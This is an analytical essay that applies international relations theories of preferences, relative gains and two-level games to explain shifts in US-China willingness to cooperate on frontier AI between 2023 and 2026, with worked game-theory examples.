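# Why states' willingness to cooperate on frontier AI rises and falls

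## What counts as cooperation, a preference and a constraint

International cooperation on frontier AI consists of the agreements and informal understandings through which governments limit, test, share or monitor the most capable AI systems. Between 2023 and 2026, governments signed some of these agreements, refused others, and let several lapse before taking them up again, sometimes under the same leaders. Scholars of international relations have long debated why states' willingness to cooperate rises and falls. They have mostly studied trade, arms and war, but their concepts apply to AI with little change.

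In 2025 the United States government opposed global rules for AI. In September 2026 it agreed with China to set up a channel for serious AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Then, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), President Donald Trump was just setting out for China, where he was to meet President Xi Jinping three days later. These decisions seem inconsistent. The people in charge may have come to want something else, or their circumstances may have changed while their aims stayed the same. It is also possible that opposing global rules, agreeing to an incident channel with a rival and denying that rival chips all follow from a single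 set of aims that never changed.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that developers are about to release. (The Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", so the term in a White House document does not necessarily mean AI that is smarter than people.) Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. The definition covers all three because a company can use chips that it does not own and that are in another country; the November rule was aimed at Chinese firms that use data centres in places such as Malaysia and Thailand. Model access is permission for a foreign government, firm or person to use or test an advanced model. Two governments can exchange testing practices without granting each other model access. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected such an exchange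 with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### Cooperation, harmony and discord

Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of how states coordinate economic policy once no single power dominates, defines cooperation more exactly than everyday speech, where the word suggests goodwill. The book distinguishes it from harmony and discord. In harmony, each government pursues its own interest with no thought for the other but happens to help the other reach its goals, so nobody needs to negotiate. Without harmony, governments may try to adjust their policies to each other's objectives, and they cooperate when these attempts make the policies more compatible. If they make no attempt, the result is discord, in which each regards the other's policy as an obstacle and holds the other responsible for it.

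Harmony, discord and cooperation can all occur in AI. Two governments would be in harmony if each paid for research into more reliable models and published the results for reasons of its own, because both would benefit without a treaty. The November chip rule produced discord, since China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed it, as Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An incident channel would be cooperation, because each government would have to tell the other things it would otherwise keep to itself.

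Cooperation therefore presupposes actual or possible conflict, because governments whose policies do not clash have nothing to adjust. Threats and punishments can help produce it. Keohane cited studies of crises and experiments with games in which strategies that included them did better than persuasion alone. Discord can also arise between governments whose aims are compatible. In his example of trade between friendly countries, every country would gain overall from open markets, but discord still tends to come first because each government shields its influential industries from the cost of adjusting and so pushes that cost onto other countries.

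Keohane's formal definition of cooperation refers to the policies that governments actually follow, so a signed agreement is weak evidence of it. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*, a news aggregator's version of the story, cites people familiar with the discussions as saying that the incident channel had not started operating as of mid-November 2026. If that is right, the two governments had agreed to cooperate on incidents but had not yet done much to carry out the agreement.

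Cooperation here means a mutual adjustment of policy that leaves each side better off than acting alone. This is narrower than Keohane's usage, which counted one country simply deferring to another as a form of adjustment, because a government that defers only when it must has not become more willing to cooperate.

### Wants, plans and circumstances

A preference is a government's ranking of final outcomes, such as security, wealth or survival, before it considers how to reach them. A policy position is the course of action the government favours after taking everything else into account. Moravcsik (2022) links the two by assuming that states are rational, in the sense that they look for the most efficient means to whatever ends they have.

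Outsiders see only the policy, which can badly mislead them about the preferences behind it. Frieden (1999) gives an example in *Actors and Preferences in International Relations* (a chapter in a volume edited by David Lake and Robert Powell). A firm wants protection from imports and values a quota at 2, a tariff at 1 and no protection at 0. The government mildly dislikes tariffs, but it dislikes quotas so much that it would rather give the firm nothing than grant one. The firm knows this, so it asks for a tariff and gets it. Anyone who watched only the lobbying would conclude that the firm likes tariffs best. If the government no longer disliked quotas so strongly, the firm would ask for a quota instead, even though its own preferences hadn't changed.

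The firm in this example wants a quota because quotas bring it more income from protection, and it wants that income for the sake of profit, so the income is an end at one level of the analysis and a means at the next. Similarly, a government restricts chips to keep its lead in AI, and it presumably wants the lead for the sake of security or wealth. Frieden allowed the lead to count as either a preference or a policy position, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary of the problem. In a study of change over several years, that flexibility could let almost any change of tactics pass for a change of preference, so it is safer to treat a lead in AI as a means until someone shows that a government wants it for its own sake. When Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, he gave a policy position and a reason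 for it, but he did not say what the leadership was for.

A government's policy depends on its beliefs and constraints as well as its preferences. A belief is what the government takes to be true, for instance about how dangerous a model is or what a rival intends. Constraints are features of the situation, such as military technology, the rival's options or the means of inspection. They determine what each policy leads to, whether or not anyone understands them.

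Lake and Powell (1999), in *Strategic Choice and International Relations*, based their method on separating actors from their environment. They described an actor by its preferences and beliefs, and an environment by the actions open to the actors and the information available to them. The analyst changes one element, holds the others constant, and works out how behaviour changes. Lake and Powell also tried to avoid explaining a change in behaviour by a change in preferences or beliefs for which they had no theory. This caution is sensible, because an analyst can attribute any policy to a new preference after the fact. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) takes a similar example from Powell's work on how economists reason. They assume that a monopoly and a firm with many competitors both want profit, even though the two behave differently.

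All this treats a government as one person, which it is not. The November chip rule came while the Trump administration was divided over foreign sales of advanced chips, as Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). The hotline and the curbs can't simply be assigned to opposing factions, because Bessent had worked on the hotline and his department helped the State Department draft the curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Lake and Powell's pragmatic answer was to treat the state's preference as the product of the struggle inside it, and to study that struggle separately when it matters. A government's ranking can then change because a different faction has won, even if no official has changed his mind.

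### Three reasons for the same change of policy

Suppose a government that has always refused to pause training its most powerful models now agrees to a joint pause with its rival.

A state's preference changes if, for example, a new leader takes office who values safety from AI more than her predecessor did. Even with the same briefing and options, the two leaders would choose differently, because she prefers a smaller gain in wealth and power with less risk of disaster, while he preferred a larger gain with more risk.

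Alternatively, the old leader may still be in office, but inspection has become easy. Suppose engineers have found a reliable way to check from outside whether a data centre is training a large model. The leader always wanted a joint pause, but he expected the rival to cheat and had no way of finding out. The new method changes his constraint, while his preference stays the same. Lake and Powell make a similar comparison with poker, where a player using ordinary cards must judge from an opponent's past behaviour whether he is bluffing, but with marked cards she knows. She wants to win equally in both games.

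The same leader is harder to classify if he agrees to the pause after an AI system does serious harm, because he has concluded that the danger is greater than he had believed. His ranking of final outcomes has not changed, since he already wanted to avoid catastrophe. The situation may not have changed either, because the models were just as dangerous the day before the accident. The textbook chapter *Interactions* likewise observes that people in a showdown that ended badly for them might have chosen differently, with the same underlying interests, if they had been certain of the result.

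This is hard to classify for two reasons. First, Lake and Powell's scheme assigns beliefs to the actor, along with preferences, but assigns the information that feeds those beliefs to the environment. News of the accident therefore belongs to the environment, while the alarm it causes belongs to the leader. Second, every model of a situation has to stop somewhere, and its final outcomes stand in for everything that happens afterwards. In Lake and Powell's example, a suspect can inform on his partner and go free. How he ranks that outcome depends on whether a mob will punish him later for talking, even though the punishment isn't in the model. Similarly, a leader who learns that a race may end in disaster will rank "both sides race" lower than he used to. This looks like a change in his preferences, but he has only changed his forecast of what a race would lead to.

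From here on, this report treats a change of belief as separate from a change of preference or constraint. If investigators traced the accident to a harmless cause, a leader should drift back to his old policy if the accident had changed his beliefs, but not if it had changed his preferences. Governments can also change each other's beliefs by sharing evidence, which they cannot easily do with preferences.

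### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Governments can agree about the danger and still fail to cooperate. The standard model of this failure is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, neither can bind the other, and each has good reason to pick the option that leaves both worse off. Here, two states each choose whether to pause the development of more powerful AI or to race. A state gets T = 5 if it races while its rival pauses, C = 3 if both pause, R = 1 if both race, and S = 0 if it pauses while its rival races. (Many textbooks use R for the reward of mutual cooperation, which is C here.) In each cell below, the first number is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

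| | State B pauses | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| State A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If State B pauses, State A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. So A does better to race whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, so does B. Both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by pausing. Neither can do better by pausing alone, because its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. Promising beforehand to pause does not help, because if A believes B's promise, A gains 2 points by breaking its own. The exact numbers do not matter as long as T > C > R > S.

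Each state in this example cares only about its own points, not about hurting the other, and both prefer a joint pause to a race. A race between two governments is therefore poor evidence that they wanted to race.

The table also makes the effect of the accident precise. Suppose each leader comes to believe that every state that races adds an expected harm of 1.5 points to both sides (an invented figure, for illustration). Advancing alone is now worth 3.5, a joint pause is still worth 3, pausing while the rival advances is worth −1.5, and a race between the two is worth −2. Racing is still the better choice if the rival pauses, but pausing is now better if the rival races. The change in belief alone has turned the prisoner's dilemma into the game called Chicken, which differs from it in how the players rank the two worst outcomes.

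Real states meet again after the first round, which may change the result. The model also assumes that both players survive. As the essay on absolute and relative gains points out, a prisoner's dilemma in which one side can eliminate the other is a different game. Some agreements hardly fit the table at all. An incident channel does not oblige either government to slow its own progress, so governments are probably much less tempted to cheat on it than on a pause. That may be one reason why Washington could agree to the channel and tighten its chip controls within two months. Bessent spoke of reducing shared risks while competing for supremacy.

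There are four competing explanations for why governments' willingness to cooperate on frontier AI rises and falls. The first is that their preferences changed, meaning they came to rank the final outcomes differently. The second is that relative gains changed, along with how damaging a conflict would be, so it became more or less dangerous to accept a rival's larger share of the benefits. The third is that monitoring and enforcement changed, making cheating easier or harder to detect and punish. The fourth is that states want a deal but are holding out for better terms because they expect to live with it for a long time.

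## The case that preferences changed

When a government signs a kind of agreement it used to refuse, the simplest explanation is that it now wants something different. Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) made the best-known case for starting with what states want. He called his theory liberal, meaning only that a state's preferences come from the society it governs. The theory doesn't predict peace or free trade, and he applied it to dictatorships, democracies, wars and trade talks.

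### Groups, states and the pattern of wants

Moravcsik's first premise is that the basic actors in world politics are individuals and private groups. They have wants before politics begins, and they turn to the state for what they can't get efficiently by themselves. In AI, these actors include chip makers looking for foreign customers, laboratories, and households that fear a data centre will raise their electricity bills. Their wants may conflict. Moravcsik expected more conflict where a powerful group can keep the gains from a policy and pass the costs and risks on to everyone else, which is roughly what critics accuse AI companies of doing.

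Next he assumed that every state represents some of these groups more fully than others. Groups gain and lose control of the state, and officials define the state's preferences from the interests of whichever groups they represent. This applies even to a dictatorship like Stalin's, which represented at least Stalin himself. A state's preferences can therefore change either because the groups it represents come to want something else or because other groups replace them.

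The last premise is that how states' preferences fit together determines what states do. If their preferences are compatible, they coexist with little conflict. If each can get what it wants only at the other's expense, they have little to bargain over and may fight. If their preferences partly overlap, as in the prisoner's dilemma, they have reason to coordinate. China's preferences therefore limit what the United States can get, and the reverse.

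The theory can explain things that a count of weapons or chips can't. American officials worry about a few North Korean warheads and not about Britain's much larger arsenal. Similarly, in the autumn of 2025 Washington kept Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then its most advanced, out of China, while Nvidia announced that it would ship 260,000 of them to South Korea, according to Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips*. (Trump then said that nobody outside the United States should have them, so the policy was less settled than this makes it sound.)

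Moravcsik counted a policy change made in response to a rival's move as a change of strategy, not of preferences. A government that spends more on arms because its rival is arming has changed its strategy, while one that spends more because a new elite wants territory has changed its preferences. By this rule, some popular accounts of AI diplomacy don't describe a change of preferences. In July 2026 a commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, held that Washington no longer expected to knock China out of the AI race and was trying to prolong its lead instead, as Asia Times (2026) reported. If that is right, American policy changed because China grew stronger, and American preferences may have stayed the same.

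### What a government can get accepted at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) described how domestic groups affect a particular negotiation. A leader plays two games at once. Negotiators reach a tentative deal at the international table, and each side's constituents accept or reject it at the domestic table. Putnam called the domestic decision ratification, but it need not involve a vote. For example, ratification fails if trade unions refuse to go along with an austerity programme their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund. A side's win-set is the set of all deals that would pass at home if constituents could only say yes or no. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

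Limits on AI can be placed on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete pause). If State A's constituents will accept anything up to 4, and State B's will accept anything from 3 upwards, the two states can agree on something between 3 and 4. If an election in A raises its ceiling to 7, a deal becomes more likely, but B can also push A to accept stricter limits. If A's ceiling instead falls to 2, no deal is possible, even if both leaders want one. Some domestic opposition can therefore improve a negotiator's terms, but too much prevents a deal. A dictator benefits less, because he can't credibly claim that his public would reject a concession. Xi would presumably find that claim harder to make than an American president who faces a hostile Congress.

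Putnam's main case was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. Within each government, a minority already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other countries were demanding. The summit gave these minorities enough influence to win. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, pretended to be reluctant and let others push him into a policy he privately wanted.

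A divided government may find it easier to cooperate. In one of Putnam's examples, 45 percent of constituents prefer deal A to no deal and no deal to deal B. Another 45 percent prefer B to no deal and no deal to A. The remaining 10 percent like B best but prefer A to no deal. Either deal would pass 55 to 45, so the negotiator can sign whichever the other side will accept. If 90 percent of constituents held the first view, only A could pass.

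The two-level game supports the view that preferences changed only in part. A win-set also grows when failing to reach an agreement would do more harm, when a treaty needs fewer votes, or when an international deal offers something that domestic politics can't. Some Americans who opposed freeing oil prices would have accepted it in return for more export jobs, and faster growth abroad could supply those jobs. Putnam stressed that this kind of bargain works without changing any constituent's preferences. Similarly, people who reject limits on American AI laboratories because China would race ahead might accept limits that bind both countries.

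Leaders also have their own preferences and can block a deal that would win ratification at home. Putnam thought that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty in 1919 with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted, but President Wilson refused them. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne 2011) uses new archival research to challenge Putnam's model more broadly. A leader's reputation also matters. The arms control article *The Ratification Premium* (2018) accepts that hawkish and dovish presidents face different domestic politics, but argues that doves can overcome their disadvantage, for instance by making deals with other elites. A president with Trump's record on China might find it easier to win support for a joint limit on AI than Joe Biden would have, even if both men wanted the same limit.

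### A new president in January 2025

A "change of preference" can mean a new leader, a shift in the balance among the groups that support a leader, or new beliefs about the risks. Each should leave different evidence.

If a new leader is the cause, policy should change when he takes office rather than in response to outside events. The evidence is stronger if he announced the change beforehand. The change of US administration in January 2025 fits this pattern well. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI stated that the country had to reduce the technology's risks to enjoy its benefits. Neither AI models nor China's options had suddenly changed when Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the 2024 Republican platform had promised. The following month, his government declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

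In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasted Trump's view of that race with Biden's. Biden's administration thought the United States could lead the race but not necessarily win it, so it tried to keep an advantage while working on dangers that both countries faced. Trump's administration believed the race could and should be won, and it cared about bias, privacy and misinformation mainly when they affected the result. It narrowed the government's work on AI safety to cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), where failures could damage national security.

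This contrast is weaker evidence about preferences than it looks, because whether the race has a finishing line is a question of fact. Two presidents who both put American security and wealth first could still choose differently if only one expected the winner to dominate the world. Werbach explained Trump's greater tolerance of trade with Chinese AI firms in the same way: if separate American and Chinese systems are only temporary, it makes sense to get as much of the world as possible running on American chips and models now. He also found that the two administrations agreed more on substance than their rhetoric suggested. January 2025 shows that it mattered who was president, but not that Trump ranked the final outcomes differently from Biden.

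### Chip makers, security officials and laboratories

A shift in influence among domestic groups should change policy without a change of leader. After a group gains or loses influence, policy should move toward what the winning group had already been asking for.

Chip exports provide the best evidence for this case. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, lobbied Trump in person for access to the Chinese market. The American Conservative's *No Blackwell Chips for Beijing*, an opinion piece supporting export controls, noted that the administration lifted restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, shortly after Huang paid for a dinner with the president at Mar-a-Lago. The timing proves little by itself, and the government also had a financial reason to allow sales. Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return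 for licences, according to UNN's *Trump announced talks between Nvidia and China after meeting with Xi Jinping*.

Chip makers had won on older products, but Huang did not get permission to sell Blackwell chips, which were among the best. Trump wanted to raise the request with Xi in October 2025, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told him that such sales would endanger national security. He dropped the idea because almost all his advisers opposed it, according to the officials' account in Mail.ru's *СМИ*, a Russian summary of a press report. However, Trump's trade representative seemed to say that the chips did come up, as UNN reported.

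A year later the two camps remained. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China and Bessent was more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By then Huang had resigned from Nvidia amid a personal scandal, and Lutnick and Trump faced a backlash over their ties to him. The tighter chip rule of 16 November 2026 would fit a decline in the chip makers' influence. But on 20 November Trump said that he wanted China to get only "older chips", which is close to his 2025 position, so the balance between the camps may have shifted less than the headlines suggested.

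Security arguments can also hide commercial motives. Moravcsik complained that scholars who explained trade barriers by fear of a rival's gains had often ignored the domestic firms that asked for the barriers. The GAIN AI Act, which Congress considered in 2025, may be an example. Supporters presented it as a defence against China, but it would also have given American companies first refusal on scarce chips bound for Chinese buyers.

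The AI laboratories had less success than either camp. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. Trump rejected calls for safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He attributed the calls to a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

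### The midterms and the remark about guardrails

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* reported that opposition to data centres and promises to regulate AI were central to winning Democratic campaigns in Nevada, Texas and Ohio. The party planned bills on electricity costs, independent safety assessments of advanced models, and companies' liability for harm, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. Two days after the vote, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent, its steepest one-day drop since April 2025, according to Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки*, citing Reuters.

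Trump first responded by declaring himself "100% in favor" of superintelligence. In a television interview that weekend, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

Voters seem to have changed the president's position, which the laboratories had been unable to do, but some evidence is against this. Trump had discussed AI with Xi in May, and his government was planning formal talks by July, so his interest in cooperating with China predated the election result. He also did not give way on data centres, the voters' clearest grievance. He still wanted companies to build them and told communities to make the companies pay.

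Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist, thought in July that Trump was courting Beijing to help his party in the midterms. Asia Times reported that Chen expected Washington's strategy of containing China to become more obvious after the vote. The chip rule of 16 November supports his prediction, but the announcement four days later does not, unless the guardrails turn out to be as ineffective as he predicted.

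An unchanged ranking would also explain what Trump did. If he most wants an American lead without limits, would settle for limits on both countries, and least wants limits on the United States alone, he would reject domestic rules in September and accept joint ones in November. His stated reasons fit this ranking. In November 2025 he warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China catch up, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reported. A year later he qualified his remark about guardrails by saying they must not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China.

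His beliefs may have changed as well. In September he told Huang that fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. By 20 November he was saying that super intelligence "may be too super". Between those statements, he replaced the White House's cyber director because of a growing number of technical outages in the United States, KJZZ reported. If new information changed his mind, people who disagree with him about much else should also have become more worried after the same outages, whatever they thought of the election. Private briefings would be better evidence of this than speeches, because a politician who has just lost Congress has good reason to sound worried about what worries voters.

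Trump was wrong to say that China had no guardrails. Werbach had found that China went further than the United States in passing AI laws, including requirements for public chatbots. If Trump meant what he said, a better briefing could change his policy without changing what he wants.

### Whether the explanation could fail

Lake and Powell warn against explaining actions by supplying preferences after the fact. An analyst could say that Trump dismissed guardrails in September because he preferred growth, tightened the chip rules on 16 November because he preferred to beat China, and announced joint guardrails on 20 November because he now preferred safety. The same method could explain anything he did. Moravcsik admitted that his central claim, that what states want mostly determines what they do, can sound like a tautology.

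He replied that analysts can measure preferences separately from the act they want to explain, by looking at prior statements, votes, lobbying and polls and by checking the order of events. In his account of the Cold War's end, economic stagnation and some ideological change came to the Soviet bloc before its foreign policy changed. Some of the American evidence meets this kind of test. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order half a year before Trump did. The Democrats' plans are on record before they take control of Congress, so analysts will be able to see whether a new majority produces a new policy.

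Lobbying is less reliable evidence of preferences, because Nvidia, like the firm in Frieden's example, may ask for what it thinks the government will grant rather than what it wants most. Polls have a different weakness, which is that they can be a poor guide to policy. IBTimes UK reported that 87 percent of Chinese respondents trusted AI in a November 2025 Edelman survey, compared with 32 percent of Americans. Yet in 2025 China came closer to having strict rules and the United States to having lenient ones, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if governments simply did what their publics wanted. Trust in AI is not the same as a view on regulating it, and Moravcsik would answer that governments represent some groups more than others. That answer is fair, but the original problem returns unless the analyst says in advance which groups count.

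### What China's government wants

These measurements are much harder in China, which has no competitive national elections and where most lobbying happens out of sight, so the best place to start is the party's published priorities. Xi has urged the country to take the lead in AI, and the government's AI+ policy of 2025 treats AI as a field of international competition and a source of growth. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June 2026 that the overriding priority was to use AI in industry, above all in factories. Werbach thought that leading Chinese developers cared less than American ones about building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. If so, Beijing might give up less than Washington by agreeing to a joint limit on the most powerful models.

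Chinese industry and the party want different things from the chip trade. Asia Times reported that some Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips badly enough to import them through smugglers and shell companies. Beijing nevertheless warned state-linked firms against Nvidia's products and urged them to buy domestic ones such as Huawei's, apparently putting self-reliance ahead of developers' convenience.

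Safety researchers in China have gained more official standing. Chinese scientists meet American colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks, and in 2025 China set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. This gives the researchers more chance to be heard, though it doesn't show that they changed the party's mind.

Some Chinese and American preferences may be converging on government surveillance, an area where few safety researchers had hoped for agreement. Werbach pointed out that American agencies under Trump were pooling data and expanding facial recognition, which brought them closer to Chinese practice. He suggested that the two governments might come to resist international limits on such uses together. He thought that both wanted to avoid accidents with the most capable models, but that neither would give up using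 AI for cyberattacks and espionage.

None of this shows a clear change in what Beijing wants. Xi was in power throughout, and the priorities his government published in 2025 are close to those Zhu described a year later. Chen thought China mainly wanted access to technology and looser export controls, neither of which he expected Washington to grant. If he was right, the case for changed preferences has to rest mostly on changes in the United States.

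## The case that relative gains and the cost of conflict changed

If Beijing's priorities stayed roughly the same while it agreed to an incident channel and a regular dialogue with Washington, one possible explanation is that the danger of letting a rival gain more from a deal fell. Realists, scholars who think the search for security dominates international politics, have long cited this danger as a main reason states reject agreements that would benefit them. The danger depends on how easily the rival could use its larger gain as a weapon, which can change even when governments' goals stay the same.

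### A penalty for the partner's larger gain

Joseph Grieco put the realist position into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state's utility from a deal is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k, which is greater than zero, is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose a deal would bring State A a gain of 4 and State B a gain of 6. A's utility is then 4 − 2k, so A signs if k is below 2. If k is 3, A's utility is −2 and it refuses, although the deal would have made it richer.

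The formula also applies to measures that hurt both sides. If a policy makes A lose 1 point and B lose 4, A's utility is −1 + 3k, which is positive whenever k is above one third. A state with k above that level would give up some of its own sales to keep something more valuable from a rival, which is one way to describe controls on chip exports.

Grieco traced states' sensitivity about their relative capabilities to their interest in survival, not to envy, in a passage that The Open University quotes in its teaching material. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist of the period, likewise thought that two states would pass up even large gains as long as each feared what the other would do with its new strength. A state should therefore have a higher k towards a rival than towards an ally. But the formula leaves this reasoning out, because k is a property of the state alone. When a government accepts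 a deal that it refused last year, the change can appear only as a fall in k, which looks like a change in the government's tastes.

### Powell's alternative

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained changes in cooperation by the constraints states face rather than by what they want. Realists were arguing at the time with neoliberal institutionalists, who were more hopeful about cooperation and thought that states mostly care about their own gains. Most scholars attributed the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. In Powell's simple game, changing the states' constraints changes both how feasible cooperation is and how much the states seem to care about relative gains. Many of the differences between the two schools are then special cases of one model.

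In this account a state cares only about its own final outcome, which also depends on what happens after a deal is signed. *The Relative Gains Problem*, a teaching summary from Game Theory 101, explains that trade makes both partners richer, and each then decides how much of the new wealth to spend on weapons and how much on things like schools and health care. Because military power is relative, a state that faces a trade deal extremely lopsided in its partner's favor may prefer no trade at all. It expects the partner to use its new wealth to take back what the state gained from the deal, and perhaps more.

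Powell (1994) took this further in a review essay. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, he argued that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. How much a state minds others gaining more than it does depends on its security environment, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence. The concern for relative gains therefore needs to be explained, not assumed.

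Only a different split will satisfy a government that dislikes its rival's gains for their own sake. If the government instead fears how the rival will use those gains, anything that makes them harder to use will help.

### The same deal at two costs of war

This example illustrates the mechanism with a much simpler setup than Powell's model. States A and B hold 10 points each, and a deal would raise A to 14 and B to 16. Afterwards, either may attack the other. The winner takes all 30 points, and each side bears a cost c whatever the result. A state's chance of winning is its own holding raised to the sixth power, divided by the sum of both holdings each raised to the sixth power, so a modest lead matters a lot. After the deal, B holds only 14 percent more than A but would win with probability 16⁶ / (14⁶ + 16⁶), or 0.69.

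B gets 16 from peace and expects 0.69 × 30 − c = 20.7 − c from attacking, so it gains by attacking whenever c is below about 4.7. A would never start the war, because it gets 14 from peace and would expect only 9.3 − c from war.

A can work out what B will do before it signs. If c is 3, A expects B to attack after the deal, which would leave A with 6.3 points on average. Without the deal, each has 10 points and neither can profit from a war with even odds, so A refuses the deal and keeps its 10. If c is 6, attacking after the deal would bring B only 14.7, less than the 16 it would have by keeping the peace. A therefore expects peace and signs, because it will end up with 14. In both cases, A's goal is to finish with as many points as possible.

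A's refusal also hurts B, which gets 10 instead of the 16 it would have received from a peaceful deal. A payment would work better than a promise not to attack, which would be worth no more than a promise to pause in the prisoner's dilemma. If B gave A 0.4 from its gain, A would have 14.4 and B 15.6. Attacking would then bring B slightly less than 15.6, so B would leave A alone and A could safely sign. With an equal split of 15 each, neither side gains from attacking at any positive c, so A always accepts. This leaves aside how hard the two would haggle over the payment, which Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, tied to how long they expect the deal to last.

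Concern about relative gains should therefore obstruct a deal less when governments can divide the proceeds finely, as they can with money or chip quotas. It is harder to see how they would divide the advantage of being first to a new military capability.

The exponent in the formula for winning matters as much as c because it determines how much an advantage improves the chance of winning. The table keeps the deal at 14 and 16 and changes only the exponent.

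| Exponent | B's chance of winning | B attacks if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0 (never) |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 9.0 |

With c at 3, A signs if the exponent is 4 and refuses if it is 6. When the exponent is 1, the chances of winning are proportional to holdings. If B attacked, it would end up on average with the 16 it already had, minus the cost of the war, so it never attacks. Powell (1996) stated more generally that where the existing division of benefits roughly matches the distribution of power, a state would gain too little by force to cover the cost of fighting, and the probability of war is zero.

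Grieco's formula fits A's two decisions equally well. A gains 4 and B gains 6, so an analyst who saw A refuse and later accept could conclude that k had fallen from above 2 to below it. A's behaviour would be consistent with that conclusion, but she would have mistaken a doubling in the cost of war for a change in A's preferences. She might then recommend exchanges and goodwill visits to make A less jealous, when A needs better defences.

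The essay on absolute and relative gains raises a more basic objection, taken from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. Anything worth fighting over can be divided, and one side's larger share is the other's smaller share, so all gains from dividing it are relative. It cites the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed by force. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change the division. The objection holds for dividing a fixed total, but in the example here the deal also raises the total from 20 to 30, and the puzzle is why A would give up its share of the increase.

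### Two states or many

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and worked out how much cooperation this would prevent. Between two states, seeking relative gains is a real obstacle and a good reason for analysts to treat world politics as a prisoner's dilemma. It matters much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors.

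A small extension of Grieco's formula shows why cooperation is easier with more states (Snidal's own proof is more general). Suppose A compares its gain with the average gain of all its rivals. With B as the only rival, that average is 6 and A is 2 behind. Suppose there is also a State C, which takes no part in the deal and gains nothing. The rivals' average drops to 3, which is below A's gain of 4, so A's utility is 4 + k. A signs however sensitive it is to relative gains. Refusing might not hold B back anyway, since B could make the deal with C instead.

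Whether this makes cooperation on AI easier depends on which states see each other as rivals. If only the United States and China can build the most capable models, and each worries only about the other, the 190 other countries make little difference. Snidal allowed that relative gains may still shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states are far more important than the rest. A leading state might then cooperate freely with middling powers but hold back with its closest competitor. The United States has treated China and South Korea differently over Blackwell chips, which fits this pattern but also fits Moravcsik's theory.

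Grieco replied to both critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He thought Snidal had chosen assumptions that allowed him to avoid the realist argument. He found Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked, and Powell defended trying out different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

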